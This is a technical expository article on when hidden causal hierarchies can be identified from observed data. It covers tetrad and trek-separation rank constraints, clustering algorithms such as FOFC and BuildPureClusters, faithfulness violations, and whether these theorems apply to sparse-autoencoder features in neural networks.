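# When hidden causal hierarchies can be recovered from observed variables, and whether the theorems apply to neural network activations

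## What it means to recover a hidden hierarchy

A latent hierarchical causal model is a statistical model in which unmeasured variables cause other unmeasured variables, level by level, and the lowest level causes the measured variables. Psychologists have long used such models for test scores. A general ability influences narrower abilities, such as vocabulary or spatial reasoning, and each of those influences the scores on a few tests. Only the scores are measured, so they are the observed variables and the abilities are the latent ones.

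A hierarchy like this can be recovered if a researcher with unlimited test scores, and no other data, could work out how many abilities lie behind the scores and which abilities influence which. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved that this is possible under certain conditions, which differ considerably from theorem to theorem. These theorems now also matter to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks and want to know whether the concepts in a network's internal activity form this kind of hierarchy.

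### The vocabulary of causal graphs

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to everything it directly causes. Following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and the node is their child. Structural equations give each variable as a function of its parents and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another.

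The running example has a root G with four latent children, L1 to L4. Each of these has three observed children: X1 to X3 under L1, X4 to X6 under L2, X7 to X9 under L3, and X10 to X12 under L4. All the equations are linear, every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, the arrows out of G have coefficient 0.8, and the arrows into observed variables have coefficient 0.9. So L1 = 0.8·G + noise and X1 = 0.9·L1 + noise. Because every variable has variance 1, the noise in each L must have variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and the noise in each X must have variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

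These equations describe causation in only one direction, so Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, write them as assignments. If an experimenter could raise L1 by one unit, X1 would rise by 0.9 on average, but changing X1 would not change L1.

The arrows also determine which variables are independent, and d-separation is the rule for finding these independences from the graph. *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) defines it through paths, which may follow arrows in either direction. A variable on a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. When the values of a set of variables C are known, a path is open if none of its non-colliders is in C and each of its colliders is in C or has a descendant in C. Two variables are d-separated given C if no path between them is open, and they are then independent given C. In the running example,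 the only path from X1 to X2 goes through L1, so knowing L1 makes X1 and X2 independent.

Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, can make its causes dependent. In Squires and Uhler's example of a family of mice, the parents' weights are independent given whether the parents carry a genetic modification for weight. If the offspring's weight is also known, the parents' weights become dependent again, since a heavy pup with a light mother probably had a heavy father.

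Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the distribution comes from a d-separation in the graph. It fails when effects cancel. If A raises D by 0.3 through B and lowers it by 0.3 through C, then A and D are uncorrelated although A causes D along two routes. For linear Gaussian models, the coefficients that cancel exactly form a set of volume zero, which is the usual defence of the assumption. Near-cancellation is more worrying. Squires and Uhler point out that a remainder of 0.0015 may look like zero in a small sample, and that stronger versions of faithfulness, which exclude near-cancellation, can fail for a large set of coefficients.

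Even with faithfulness, independences often leave some arrows undirected. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and no other independence. They are therefore Markov equivalent. A Markov equivalence class consists of all the DAGs with the same d-separations. The graph A → B ← C belongs to a different class because its A and C are independent but become dependent given B. Verma and Pearl (1990) gave a graphical criterion for equivalence in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. As stated in *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026), two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the same pairs joined, ignoring direction) and the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them.

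In the running example, no variable has two parents, so the graph has no v-structures, and reversing the arrow between G and L1 leaves every d-separation unchanged. L1 is then the root, with G as its child and L2, L3 and L4 as its grandchildren. Reversing the arrow between G and L2, L3 or L4 instead has the same effect. If observed variables must stay at the bottom, the equivalence class contains five graphs, and in four of them the top variable is one that the original graph has on its second level. With Gaussian noise, the five graphs also produce exactly the same distributions, so no other statistic could distinguish them. "Recovering the hierarchy" can therefore mean recovering which variables are connected without determining which one is at the top.

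Most of the theorems also refer to pure children. A pure child of a latent variable has that variable as its only parent. For example, X1 is a pure child of L1, and L1 is a pure child of G. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (Huang et al., 2022) extends the term to sets, so that if L2 also had an arrow into X1, X1 would be a pure child of the pair {L1, L2} and no longer of L1. In the data, the clearest evidence of a latent variable comes from its pure children. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang et al., 2023) gives a simple example of the problem that arises without them. If two latent variables have exactly the same children, no method can distinguish them without further assumptions.

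### What there is to identify

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observed data. Identifiability depends on the class of models considered, not on the estimation method, and more data cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

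Their illustration is a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. Someone who sees only the heads and tails can learn the probability of heads as precisely as they like, but that probability depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two.

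The definition is too strict for latent variables if taken literally. Replacing L1 with −L1 and flipping the sign of every coefficient on its arrows leaves the joint distribution of all twelve observed variables unchanged. If the variance of L1 were not fixed at 1, L1 could also be rescaled. Theorems therefore establish identifiability up to a stated ambiguity. A classical result, which *Gaussian Process Structural Equation Models with Latent Variables* (2010) uses as a starting point, applies to the lower half of the running example. If a latent variable has three observed pure children with linear equations, the children's coefficients and noise variances are identifiable up to the scale and sign of the latent variable. This result assumes we already know which observed variables have the same latent parent, which is much of what a discovery method has to find out.

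Theorems that call a hidden hierarchy "identifiable" differ in what they recover. The most basic result is the number of latent variables and their place in the graph. The running example has five latent variables, and one of them, G, has no observed children, so it affects the data only through L1 to L4. A theorem may also recover the links and then their directions, though sometimes only up to an equivalence class. For linear models, Huang and colleagues show that the Markov equivalence class of the whole graph can be recovered.

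None of this gives the values of the latent variables, such as how much general ability a particular person has. Kong and colleagues treat estimating those values as a separate goal. For each latent variable z, they want an estimate ẑ = h(z), where h is some unknown invertible function, so that ẑ contains all the information in z and none from other variables. In their models z may be a vector, in which case block-wise and component-wise recovery differ. Suppose z is the horizontal and vertical position of an object in a picture. Block-wise recovery yields two numbers that together determine the position, but each may mix the two coordinates. Component-wise recovery yields one number that depends only on the horizontal coordinate and another that depends only on the vertical, in unknown order and on unknown, possibly nonlinear, scales.

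*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes that component-wise recovery is the usual goal in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. This generally requires extra assumptions. Kong and colleagues give the examples of data from several distributions and sparse links between latent and observed variables.

A graph can be recoverable even when the exact values of its latent variables are not. The running example has 17 independent sources of variation, one per variable, but only 12 observed numbers per case, so no formula can recover all the latent values exactly. The best linear prediction of L1 from X1, X2 and X3 accounts for about 93% of L1's variance, and the best linear prediction of G from all 12 observed variables accounts for about 85% of G's. Collecting more cases does not raise either percentage,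 because the unexplained variance comes from noise in each case.

A theorem that guarantees recovery of the latent variables' values has to exclude this situation. Kong and colleagues exclude it by explicitly assuming that every latent variable and every noise term is a differentiable function of the observed variables, an assumption that the running example violates.

### Why nothing is recoverable without assumptions

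The oldest obstacle comes from factor analysis. Suppose the observed vector is x = As, where s is a vector of independent Gaussian factors with variance 1 and A is a matrix of coefficients. Let U be any rotation matrix, so that UᵀU = I, and define new factors s′ = Us and new coefficients A′ = AUᵀ. Then A′s′ = AUᵀUs = As, so the data are the same. The new factors are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, because the density of such a vector depends only on its length, which a rotation preserves. Every rotation therefore gives another model that satisfies the same assumptions and fits the data equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues show this directly for the case where A is itself a rotation. The density of x is then proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which does not depend on A.

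This affects the graph as well as the values of the factors. Let X = s1 and Y = s2, so that each observed variable has its own cause and the two variables are unrelated. If we instead take a = (s1 + s2)/√2 and b = (s1 − s2)/√2 as the factors, then X = (a + b)/√2 and Y = (a − b)/√2, and both factors cause both variables. The distribution of X and Y is the same under both descriptions.

The pattern of missing arrows in the running example rules out arbitrary mixing of L1 to L4, because each X has only one latent parent. If L1 to L4 are mixed into four new variables in any way that goes beyond reordering, rescaling or changing signs, at least some of the X's will need two or more parents. A researcher who assumes one latent parent per X can therefore rule out all the mixed versions, provided the assumption is correct.

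The rotational symmetry is specific to the Gaussian distribution, so another way to remove it is to assume non-Gaussian noise. If the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and the mixing is linear and invertible, then linear ICA recovers them up to order and scale.

Non-Gaussianity is no longer enough once the functions may be nonlinear. The reason is a 1952 construction by Darmois, which Hyvärinen and colleagues retell and which can be illustrated with people's heights and weights. Suppose we compute each person's weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so they are two independent "sources" that generate the data through an invertible function.

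But the construction could also start from height plus weight, or almost any other function of the two. Pairing that value with the percentile of weight among people who share it gives another pair of independent sources. A further transformation can give each source any distribution, so no assumption about the shape of the distributions will identify the true pair.

Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and constructed parameterised families of them. These solutions differ by more than the reordering and rescaling possible in the linear case. They proved uniqueness only in narrow settings. In two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal (it preserves angles) and some further assumptions hold.

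Hyvärinen and colleagues review later proofs that instead use dependence over time, or an additional observed variable that shifts the sources' distributions. The theorems on latent hierarchies rely mainly on assumptions about the graph, such as that every latent variable has enough pure children. They also require linearity or smoothness conditions.

### Concepts inside a network

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. This running total is called the residual stream. It has one vector per token position, and researchers can record it after any layer. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 coordinates.

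Single coordinates rarely match anything a person would name. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, the residual stream holds many more concepts than it has coordinates, each concept is a direction, and only a few are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this sparsity. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE feature, which is active on a token when its direction is in the sum. The SAE for Llama in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) has 65,536 features, and those for the much smaller GPT-2 in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) each have about 32,000, for activation vectors with 768 coordinates.

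The practical motive for wanting a hierarchy is that an unordered list of tens of thousands of features is hard to use. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, point out that steering a model (changing its behaviour by changing its features) requires finding and adjusting many related features one by one. If "animal" were the parent of "dog", "cat" and other animal features, one could adjust them all through it. They found that SAEs trained on visual data offer a reasonable basis for such hierarchies, but that the structure often suffers from absorption, in which the general feature activates weakly or not at all when the specific one is active.

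Identifiability matters because a method can output a hierarchy even when the activations don't determine one. If several hierarchies fit equally well, "animal above dog" may reflect little more than how the SAE was trained. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that identifiability theorems can strengthen such claims if their assumptions hold for the model being studied and the remaining ambiguity is tolerable. Its worked example concerns a flat set of concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders, trained on pairs of samples that differ in a few unknown concepts, provably recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale.

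"Animal" is also above "dog" in a different sense than G is above L1. Every dog is an animal by definition, whereas G only partly determines L1, which also has its own noise. Spirtes and Zhang warn that logical relations can produce correlations without causation. A year's GDP, for example, is the sum of its monthly figures and correlates with each of them, but the monthly figures do not cause the annual one. A causal discovery algorithm that receives only these figures cannot distinguish this logical relation from a causal one, and the same is true of "dog" and "animal".

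## Rank constraints on covariances, from tetrads to treks

In the running example, every pair of observed variables is correlated, and stays correlated whichever other observed variables a researcher controls for. The graph's many d-separations all require conditioning on a latent variable, so independence tests on X1 to X12 find every pair dependent and can't show that the variables fall into four clusters, each with its own latent parent. But some of the covariances satisfy equations that follow from the graph whatever the coefficients are, and a researcher can check these equations without measuring any latent variable.

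### Four variables with one cause

The oldest of these equations comes from the study of intelligence. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, argued that one general ability underlies people's results on quite different tests. Suppose the scores on four tests follow Xi = λi·L + noise for i = 1 to 4, where L is the general ability and has variance φ. The noise terms are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance of two different tests, which is σij = λi·λj·φ.

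There are three ways to split the four tests into two pairs. For the first, the product of the two covariances is σ12σ34 = λ1λ2λ3λ4φ². The other two splits give the same product, since each of them also uses every coefficient once. Hence

σ12σ34 = σ13σ24 = σ14σ23.

Any two of the three equalities, called vanishing tetrads, imply the third. For example, σ13σ24 − σ14σ23 is the determinant of the 2 by 2 block of covariances with rows X1 and X2 and columns X3 and X4. Its rows are λ1φ·(λ3, λ4) and λ2φ·(λ3, λ4), which are proportional because X1 and X2 covary with X3 and X4 only through the single variable L. The block therefore has rank 1, and its determinant is 0.

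Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) use this case in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* to explain why ranks are so useful when some variables are hidden. L d-separates {X1, X2} from {X3, X4}, but testing the implied conditional independence requires data on L. The rank of the covariance block depends only on the four observed variables. They add that when all variables are observed, ranks and conditional independences are equally informative about the graph.

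A discovery method needs the converse result. If all three tetrad equalities hold among four correlated variables in a faithful linear model, then some single variable d-separates the four from one another. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) credits the proof to Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*. The separating variable could itself be observed. If it were X1, for example, the partial correlation of X2 and X3 given X1 would be zero, which the researcher can check.

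One vanishing tetrad alone is much weaker evidence. Silva and colleagues consider two correlated latent variables, one with children X1 and X2 and the other with children X3 and X4. The only tetrad equality that holds is σ13σ24 = σ14σ23. The same is true if one latent variable causes all four and either X1 also affects X2 directly or X3 affects X4 directly. The three graphs differ in the number of latent variables and in which observed variables affect each other. Silva and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm, FindHidden, for returning one such graph without reporting that others fit equally well.

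### Clustering the observed variables

To get from quartets to a whole model, Silva and colleagues look for a pure measurement model, in which each observed variable has one latent parent, no observed parent, and noise that is independent of the other noise terms. The latent variables may form any acyclic graph. The bottom level of the running example is a pure measurement model.

In the running example, two observed variables in the same cluster have correlation 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and two in different clusters have correlation 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.5184. We can then compare four kinds of quartet.

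| Quartet | Products for the three splits into pairs | Equalities that hold |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3, X4 | 0.420, 0.420, 0.420 | all three |
| X1, X2, X4, X5 | 0.656, 0.269, 0.269 | one |
| X1, X2, X4, X7 | 0.420, 0.269, 0.269 | one |
| X1, X4, X7, X10 | 0.269, 0.269, 0.269 | all three |

So a quartet can pass all three tests without being siblings. X1, X2, X3 and X4 pass because L1 d-separates them from one another, even though X4 is not a child of L1. X1, X4, X7 and X10 have four different parents, but they also pass because G d-separates them.

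Kummerfeld and Ramsey's (2016) FindOneFactorClusters (FOFC) algorithm, from *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models*, gets around this by testing triples. *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) describes its first step as a search for all pure triples. A triple is pure if its tetrads with any fourth variable all vanish. In the running example, {X1, X2, X3} is pure because its tetrads vanish with each of the nine remaining variables. {X1, X4, X7} is not pure, because its tetrads vanish with X10 but not with X2. Neither is {X1, X2, X4}, whose tetrads vanish with X3 but not with X5. Only four of the 220 triples are pure, and they are the four clusters. When a cluster has more than three members, FOFC merges the overlapping triples. Each cluster gets one latent parent.

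BuildPureClusters, the algorithm of Silva and colleagues, also uses tetrads to show that two variables cannot have the same parent. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), the online reprint of a 2003 conference paper from the same group, gives the argument. In one example, all tetrads vanish in {X1, X2, X3, X4} and also in {X1, X4, X5, X6}. If X1 and X4 had the same latent parent, that parent would have to d-separate all six variables, so every tetrad among the six would vanish. Then σ(X1,X2)·σ(X4,X5) would equal σ(X1,X4)·σ(X2,X5), but the first product is 0.656 and the second is 0.269, so X1 and X4 must have different parents.

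Real questionnaires and instruments rarely have only pure indicators. If L2 also had an arrow into X3, then X3 and X4 would share a cause besides L1. The equalities involving σ34 would fail, and {X1, X2, X3} would no longer be a pure triple. If L1 had a fourth child that was pure, FOFC could leave out X3 and form a triple from the other three. Otherwise only X1 and X2 would remain, and FOFC would not detect L1. Silva and colleagues accept this kind of loss and search for a subset of the observed variables that measures the latent variables purely. According to Spirtes (2013), in *Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models*, BuildPureClusters returns either "Can't tell" or a class of graphs that all imply the same vanishing tetrads and partial correlations.

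The proof of correctness assumes that no observed variable causes a latent one, that every variable is a linear function of its parents plus noise, and that the distribution is faithful. Given the clusters, Silva and colleagues use the pure indicators to test independences among the latent variables and recover the Markov equivalence class of the graph that connects the latent variables. In their simulations, this procedure identified the structure more accurately than factor analysis did.

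In the running example, however, this second stage does not recover G. The method places a latent variable only over a cluster of observed variables, and G has no observed children. L1 to L4 all depend on one another through G, and any two of them remain dependent after conditioning on any subset of the others. A search over the four alone would therefore link all six pairs.

### The trek rule

Finding G requires knowing which ranks a graph with several levels implies. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2008), in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*, determine these ranks for every directed acyclic graph with linear equations, using treks.

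A trek between variables A and B consists of two directed paths that start at the same variable, called the top, with one path ending at A and the other at B. Either path may have no arrows, so the single arrow A → B is a trek with top A. No trek contains a collider, because the arrows in both paths point away from the top.

The trek rule gives the covariance of two variables as a sum over all treks between them. Each trek contributes the noise variance of its top multiplied by every coefficient along its two paths. (For a root such as G, the noise variance is the whole variance.) There are two treks between X1 and X2:

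- One has L1 at the top and contributes 0.36 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2916.
- The other has G at the top, and both of its paths pass through L1. It contributes 1 × (0.8 × 0.9)² = 0.5184.

The total is 0.81, as before. Wright's method of path analysis is shorter. It counts only simple treks, whose two paths share only the top variable, and uses that variable's full variance. The only simple trek here has L1 at the top and contributes 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The only trek between X1 and X4 goes through G and contributes 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.5184.

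Since all variables have variance 1, these covariances are also the correlations. Three blocks of them matter for what follows.

| Rows | Columns | Entries | Determinant | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | X4, X7 | all 0.5184 | 0 | 1 |
| X1, X4 | X2, X7 | 0.81 for X1 with X2, otherwise 0.5184 | 0.151 | 2 |
| X1, X4 | X7, X10 | all 0.5184 | 0 | 1 |

Identical entries make the zeros look like a product of the symmetric example, but different coefficients on every arrow would give the same ranks.

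### The trek separation theorem

Let A and B be the sets of variables that index the rows and columns of a covariance block, and let C_A and C_B also be sets of variables. The pair (C_A, C_B) t-separates A from B if every trek from a variable in A to a variable in B has a member of C_A on the path that ends in A, or a member of C_B on the path that ends in B. The trek's top variable lies on both paths. The four sets may overlap.

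Sullivant and colleagues proved that if the pair (C_A, C_B) t-separates A from B, the rank of the block is at most the number of variables in C_A plus the number in C_B. The rank equals the smallest such total for all but a negligible set of coefficient values. In the 2 by 2 case, a tetrad vanishes for all coefficients exactly when a single variable, placed in either C_A or C_B, blocks every trek between A and B. Earlier researchers had proved this special case, the tetrad representation theorem, with a longer and more complicated proof.

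In the running example, every trek from {X1, X4} to {X7, X10} goes through G, so ({G}, ∅) is a blocking pair of size 1. The treks from {X1, X4} to {X2, X7} include one between X1 and X2 that has top L1 and avoids G, and one between X4 and X7 that avoids L1. No single variable blocks both, so the rank is 2.

A researcher who sees only the ranks cannot identify the graph from one block. The rank of {X1, X4} against {X7, X10} shows that a single variable connects the four clusters, but that variable could be L1, with arrows directly to L2, L3 and L4. In that graph, L1 would also block every trek from {X1, X4} to {X2, X7}, so the covariance block for those two sets would have rank 1. Its actual rank is 2, which excludes L1, and the corresponding blocks exclude L2, L3 and L4. So there must be a fifth latent variable, even though none of the twelve observed variables is its child.

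The ranks still don't determine whether G is at the top, because all five graphs in the equivalence class imply the same ranks. They also give only the number of blocking variables, not their identity. For example, either L1 or G could block the treks between {X1, X2} and {X4, X7}. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* therefore restricts the graph and combines many ranks in a search that builds the hierarchy upwards from the observed variables.

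### Blocking treks without d-separating

Trek separation includes d-separation as a special case. For Gaussian variables, A and B are independent given C exactly when the covariance block with rows A ∪ C and columns B ∪ C has rank equal to the number of variables in C. If L1 were observed, the block with rows X1 and L1 and columns X2 and L1 would have entries 0.81, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Its determinant would be 0.81 − 0.9² = 0, so its rank would be 1, and X1 and X2 are therefore independent given L1.

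Other rank constraints have no such translation. Sullivant and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of five variables and five arrows. One graph that fits their description has the arrows V1 → V4, V2 → V4, V3 → V4, V2 → V5 and V4 → V5. Every trek from {V1, V3} to {V4, V5} passes through V4 on its right side, so (∅, {V4}) is a blocking pair and the covariance block with rows V1, V3 and columns V4, V5 has rank 1. If V1 and V3 have variance 1 and the coefficients are 0.5 for V1 → V4, 0.4 for V3 → V4 and 0.6 for V4 → V5, the block's first row is 0.5 and 0.30 and its second row is 0.4 and 0.24. The determinant is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.

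Yet V4 does not d-separate V1 from V5, because it is a collider on the path V1 → V4 ← V2 → V5 and conditioning on it opens that path. Treks contain no colliders, which is why V4 can block every trek without making V1 and V5 independent.

Because there are two blocking sets, the rank of a covariance block can be smaller than the number of variables needed to d-separate the two groups, which matters when using rank to count latent variables. Sullivant and colleagues illustrate this with "spider" graphs, in which one variable c belongs to both C_A and C_B. Suppose that, for i = 1, 2, 3, c causes a_i and b_i, t_i causes c and a_i, and s_i causes c and b_i. Every trek from an a to a b passes through c on one side or the other, so ({c}, {c}) is a blocking pair and the 3 by 3 covariance block between the a's and the b's has rank 2. But d-separating the a's from the b's takes four variables, because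 conditioning on c connects every t with every s, so one must also condition on all the t's or all the s's.

A rank of 2 therefore does not always mean that two latent variables separate the groups. But Huang and colleagues prove that, in the hierarchies they allow, the rank of a large enough block equals the size of the smallest set of latent variables that d-separates its rows from its columns.

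### Why the theorem holds

The proof reduces a question about determinants to one about paths that do not meet. Let Φ be the diagonal matrix of noise variances, L the matrix of coefficients, and M = (I − L)⁻¹. The (i, j) entry of M is the sum, over all directed paths from i to j, of the product of the coefficients along the path. The covariance matrix is MᵀΦM, which is the trek rule in matrix form.

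Now take A and B with k variables each. The Cauchy–Binet formula, which expands the determinant of a product of matrices, gives

det Σ(A,B) = sum over S of φ(S) · det M(S,A) · det M(S,B),

where S runs over all sets of k variables and φ(S) is the product of their noise variances. Each S has its own product φ(S), so terms for different S cannot cancel for all parameter values. The determinant is identically zero only if every term is.

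For {X1, X4} against {X2, X7}, only S = {L1, G} contributes. M has entries 0.9 from L1 to X1, 0 from L1 to X4, and 0.72 from G to both X1 and X4, so det M(S,A) = 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. det M(S,B) is also 0.648 by symmetry. With φ(S) = 0.36 × 1, the product is 0.36 × 0.648² ≈ 0.151, the same value as before.

By the Gessel–Viennot–Lindström lemma, a classical result in combinatorics, det M(S,A) is a signed sum over systems of k directed paths from S to A in which no two paths share a variable. If no such system exists, the determinant is zero. Combining both factors shows that det Σ(A,B) can be nonzero exactly when k treks connect the members of A to those of B one to one, so that no two of their A-side paths meet and no two of their B-side paths meet. For {X1, X4} and {X2, X7}, the treks X1 ← L1 → X2 and X4 ← L2 ← G → L3 → X7 satisfy this condition. For {X1, X4} and {X7, X10}, any two treks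 meet at G, so the determinant is zero.

The last step is to count the treks that don't meet. Sullivant and colleagues make a second copy of the graph with all arrows reversed, and add an arrow from each variable in this copy to the same variable in the original. A trek becomes one directed path that climbs through the reversed copy, crosses over at the top of the trek and descends through the original. Menger's theorem states that the largest number of such paths that share no variables equals the smallest number of variables whose removal cuts all of them. The variables removed from the reversed copy form C_A, and those removed from the original form C_B. A variable like c in the spider counts twice because it has to be removed from both copies.

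### Where linearity is needed

The theorem assumes linear equations throughout. Spirtes showed that the upper bound on the rank still holds when the relations above the blocking variables are nonlinear and even contain feedback loops, as long as the part of the graph below those variables is linear and free of them.

In the running example, this makes the rank constraints behind the clusters more robust to nonlinearity than the one used to find G. If the arrows out of G become nonlinear, L1 still blocks every trek from {X1, X2} to the rest, and X1 and X2 are still linear functions of L1, so the covariance block between {X1, X2} and {X4, X7} keeps rank 1. But G is the blocking variable for the rank constraint used to find it, so the same guarantee would require linear equations from G down to at least one side of that covariance block.

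When latent variables are related nonlinearly, the covariance rank can overstate how many there are. Let G be Gaussian with variance 1, let L1 and L3 equal G plus noise, and let L2 and L4 equal G² − 1 plus noise. The covariance is 1 between L1 and L3, 2 between L2 and L4, and 0 between L1 and L4 and between L2 and L3. The block {X1, X4} against {X7, X10} now has rank 2, so an analyst who assumed linearity would infer two latent variables where there is one. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses a different rank condition for nonlinear models, but its full procedure still requires pure clusters of observed variables.

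### Generic ranks and near-violations

Inferring the graph from the ranks requires rank faithfulness, the assumption that every rank constraint in the distribution would hold for any coefficients on the same graph. The main argument for this assumption, as for ordinary faithfulness, is that the exceptions have no volume in the space of possible parameter values. They satisfy an additional polynomial equation, so they form a surface of lower dimension. The theorem expresses this with the word "generic", which Sullivant and colleagues use for a property that holds on a dense open subset of that space.

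A violation is still easy to construct. Suppose two independent latent variables P and Q, each with variance 1, both cause X1 to X4, with coefficients ai from P to Xi and bi from Q to Xi. The covariance block of {X1, X2} against {X3, X4} has determinant (a1b2 − a2b1)(a3b4 − a4b3). The graph allows rank 2, but the rank falls to 1 if X1 and X2 depend on P and Q in the same proportion.

Coefficients that only come close to this are a bigger problem. Suppose X1 = 0.6P + 0.5Q and X2 = 0.5P + 0.4Q, each plus noise, and X3 and X4 have coefficients (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The covariances are 0.56 and 0.54 in the first row and 0.46 and 0.44 in the second, so the determinant is −0.002. In a modest sample, the block would look the same as one produced by a single latent variable.

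The running example also gives near-zero determinants when the latent variables are very strongly or very weakly correlated. If the arrows out of G have coefficient a instead of 0.8, and the variances stay at 1, the determinant of {X1, X4} against {X2, X7} is 0.6561·a²(1 − a²). This is 0.151 at a = 0.8. It drops to about 0.025 at a = 0.98, because L1 to L4 are then almost the same variable, and to about 0.006 at a = 0.1, because the clusters are then almost unrelated. Spirtes warns that correlations very close to 0 or 1 can produce near-zero determinants, and that an algorithm based on rank tests would then probably err unless the sample were unrealistically large. Spirtes nevertheless regards the simulations and applications of BuildPureClusters as evidence that it works at reasonable sample sizes. The Tetrad manual's *FOFC* page lists highly correlated factors and weak loadings (small coefficients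 on the observed variables) among that algorithm's limitations.

In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) measured how common near-violations are for partial correlations. They drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1, fixed all noise variances at 1, and called a distribution λ-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero exceeds λ in absolute value. The near-violations fill a layer around each surface of exact violations, and unlike the surface, the layer has volume. Large graphs have many such surfaces, often strongly curved, so the layers can take up most of the space of coefficients.

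In their simulations with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, the share of coefficient values that failed the condition was nearly 1 for λ = 0.1, about 0.9 for λ = 0.01 and still about 0.7 for λ = 0.001. The threshold relevant in practice shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so λ = 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 cases.

The failing share is smaller for trees. For a tree with p variables, Uhler and colleagues prove that it is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1). With the 17 variables of the running example, and treating the latent ones as observed, that is at least 81% for λ = 0.1 and 15% for λ = 0.01. Excluding small coefficients greatly reduces the share for trees, because weak dependences in a tree arise only from multiplying weak links. It hardly helps in graphs with many parallel routes between two variables, where strong effects can cancel. This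 is a problem for hierarchies in which variables have several latent parents, because those parents often share causes, which creates parallel routes.

The same geometry applies to the ranks used for latent variables, because a vanishing partial correlation is itself a rank constraint, and every other rank constraint is also a set of polynomial equations in the coefficients. The percentages, however, do not transfer directly to those ranks.

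Near-violations also limit what a consistency proof can guarantee. Silva and colleagues prove that their procedure is pointwise consistent, meaning that for each fixed model the probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. But the sample size needed for a small error depends on the unknown model, and near-violations can make it arbitrarily large. Uniform consistency would require one sample size that is enough for every model in the class. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) argues that, without substantial background knowledge, uniform consistency requires something close to strong faithfulness. The paper also notes that lowering λ does not necessarily make the excluded set arbitrarily small when the coefficients have no upper limit. A researcher with a finite sample has to decide whether a determinant like −0.002 is zero, and that decision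 depends on the statistical test as much as on the graph.

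## Recovering a linear hierarchy layer by layer from ranks

One covariance block was enough to show that the running example contains a fifth latent variable. Recovering a whole hierarchy takes many such blocks, and there are too many possible graphs to check each one against them. Dong and colleagues estimate that for a problem with 15 observed and 4 latent variables, listing the graphs alone would take their program 10^66 seconds. Huang and colleagues' algorithm builds the graph upwards from the data. It finds the latent variables just above the observed ones, treats them as if they were observed, looks for the latent variables above those, and continues until nothing is left to group.

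The method applies to linear models in which only the lowest variables are observed. A variable may have several latent parents, and more than one path may connect two variables.

### How many neighbours a latent variable needs

A block with one row has rank at most 1, whatever the graph. Showing that k variables separate two groups requires a block with at least k+1 rows and k+1 columns. In Huang and colleagues' conditions, the rows come from pure children and the columns from other neighbours, where a neighbour is any parent or child. A single latent variable therefore needs two pure children and two other neighbours. L1 has X1 and X2 as pure children, and X3 and G as other neighbours. G has L1 and L2 as pure children, and L3 and L4 as other neighbours. Pure children can be latent, so G qualifies even though none of its children are observed.

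If L4 and its children were missing, G would have one neighbour too few, and a researcher could no longer detect it from the ranks. Each pair of L1, L2 and L3 would have a correlation of 0.64. But a graph without G, in which L1 causes L2 and both cause L3, gives the same correlations if L2 = 0.64·L1 + noise and L3 = 0.39·L1 + 0.39·L2 + noise. The nine observed variables then have the same covariances too. Huang and colleagues note that k+1 other neighbours are sufficient, but that k are often enough. Here, k would be enough only if the researcher could rule out the triangle of arrows between L1, L2 and L3.

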